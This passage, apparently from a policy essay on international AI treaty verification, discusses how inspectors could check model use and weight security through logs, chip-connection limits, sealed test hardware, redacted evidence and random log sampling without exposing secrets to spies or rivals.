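The criticism is sound for treaties that limit what a model can do. It applies less to diversion, where inspectors mainly need to know who used a model and for what. They could look for evidence of that in logs, chip-hours and interviews without matching the model's intelligence. Rost also overstates the contrast, because the IAEA cannot prove that a state has no undeclared plants either, as the case of Iraq showed.

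### Access without giving away the secrets

Foreign inspectors confirming that the AI's weights were secure would learn where they were, how many guards protected them and which cables left the building, all of which would be useful to a spy. An attacker could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets, and Iran objected to revealing where its uranium was for the same reason. Logs of questions put to the AI would show what scientists were working on, and the code that inspectors want to check may contain the methods that rivals most want to steal.

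The least intrusive inspections avoid the code. Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could be used to answer questions in text, but its outside connections would be too slow for it to join other groups efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could verify the limit by checking the cables. These checks would reveal little about what users had asked, so they could not replace a log.

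When inspectors do need to examine a model, both sides could first approve a test program and run it in a sealed part of a chip that hides the weights from the inspectors and the test from the host. The inspectors would learn only the result. The same hardware could help confirm that the host had not substituted a harmless model for the one it really uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a determined state. The value of a result also depends on the quality of the test. The host state might have a motive to deceive the evaluators, even though a scientific AI would not.

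Redaction is simpler and already in use. METR saw evidence that Anthropic would not publish, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of it. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could see the same evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion. That would add assurance, but more people could then leak the evidence, so the evaluator's staff would need vetting and should not bring in devices or take out copies.

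Inspectors also do not need some of the secrets that thieves want most, such as how long the guards take to arrive. To check a log of the AI's use, an inspector could choose entries at random and read them on the custodian's premises, with users' names removed unless an entry looked suspicious. The custodian should not choose the entries, because it would know which ones to avoid.

Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible, so governments would have to agree on how much of each to give up. A jointly trusted data centre would let two governments compare results without handing over their models, but it would hold both governments' secrets. Thieves would have more reason to attack it than to attack either government's own site, and it would be unsafe to let either government guard it alone.
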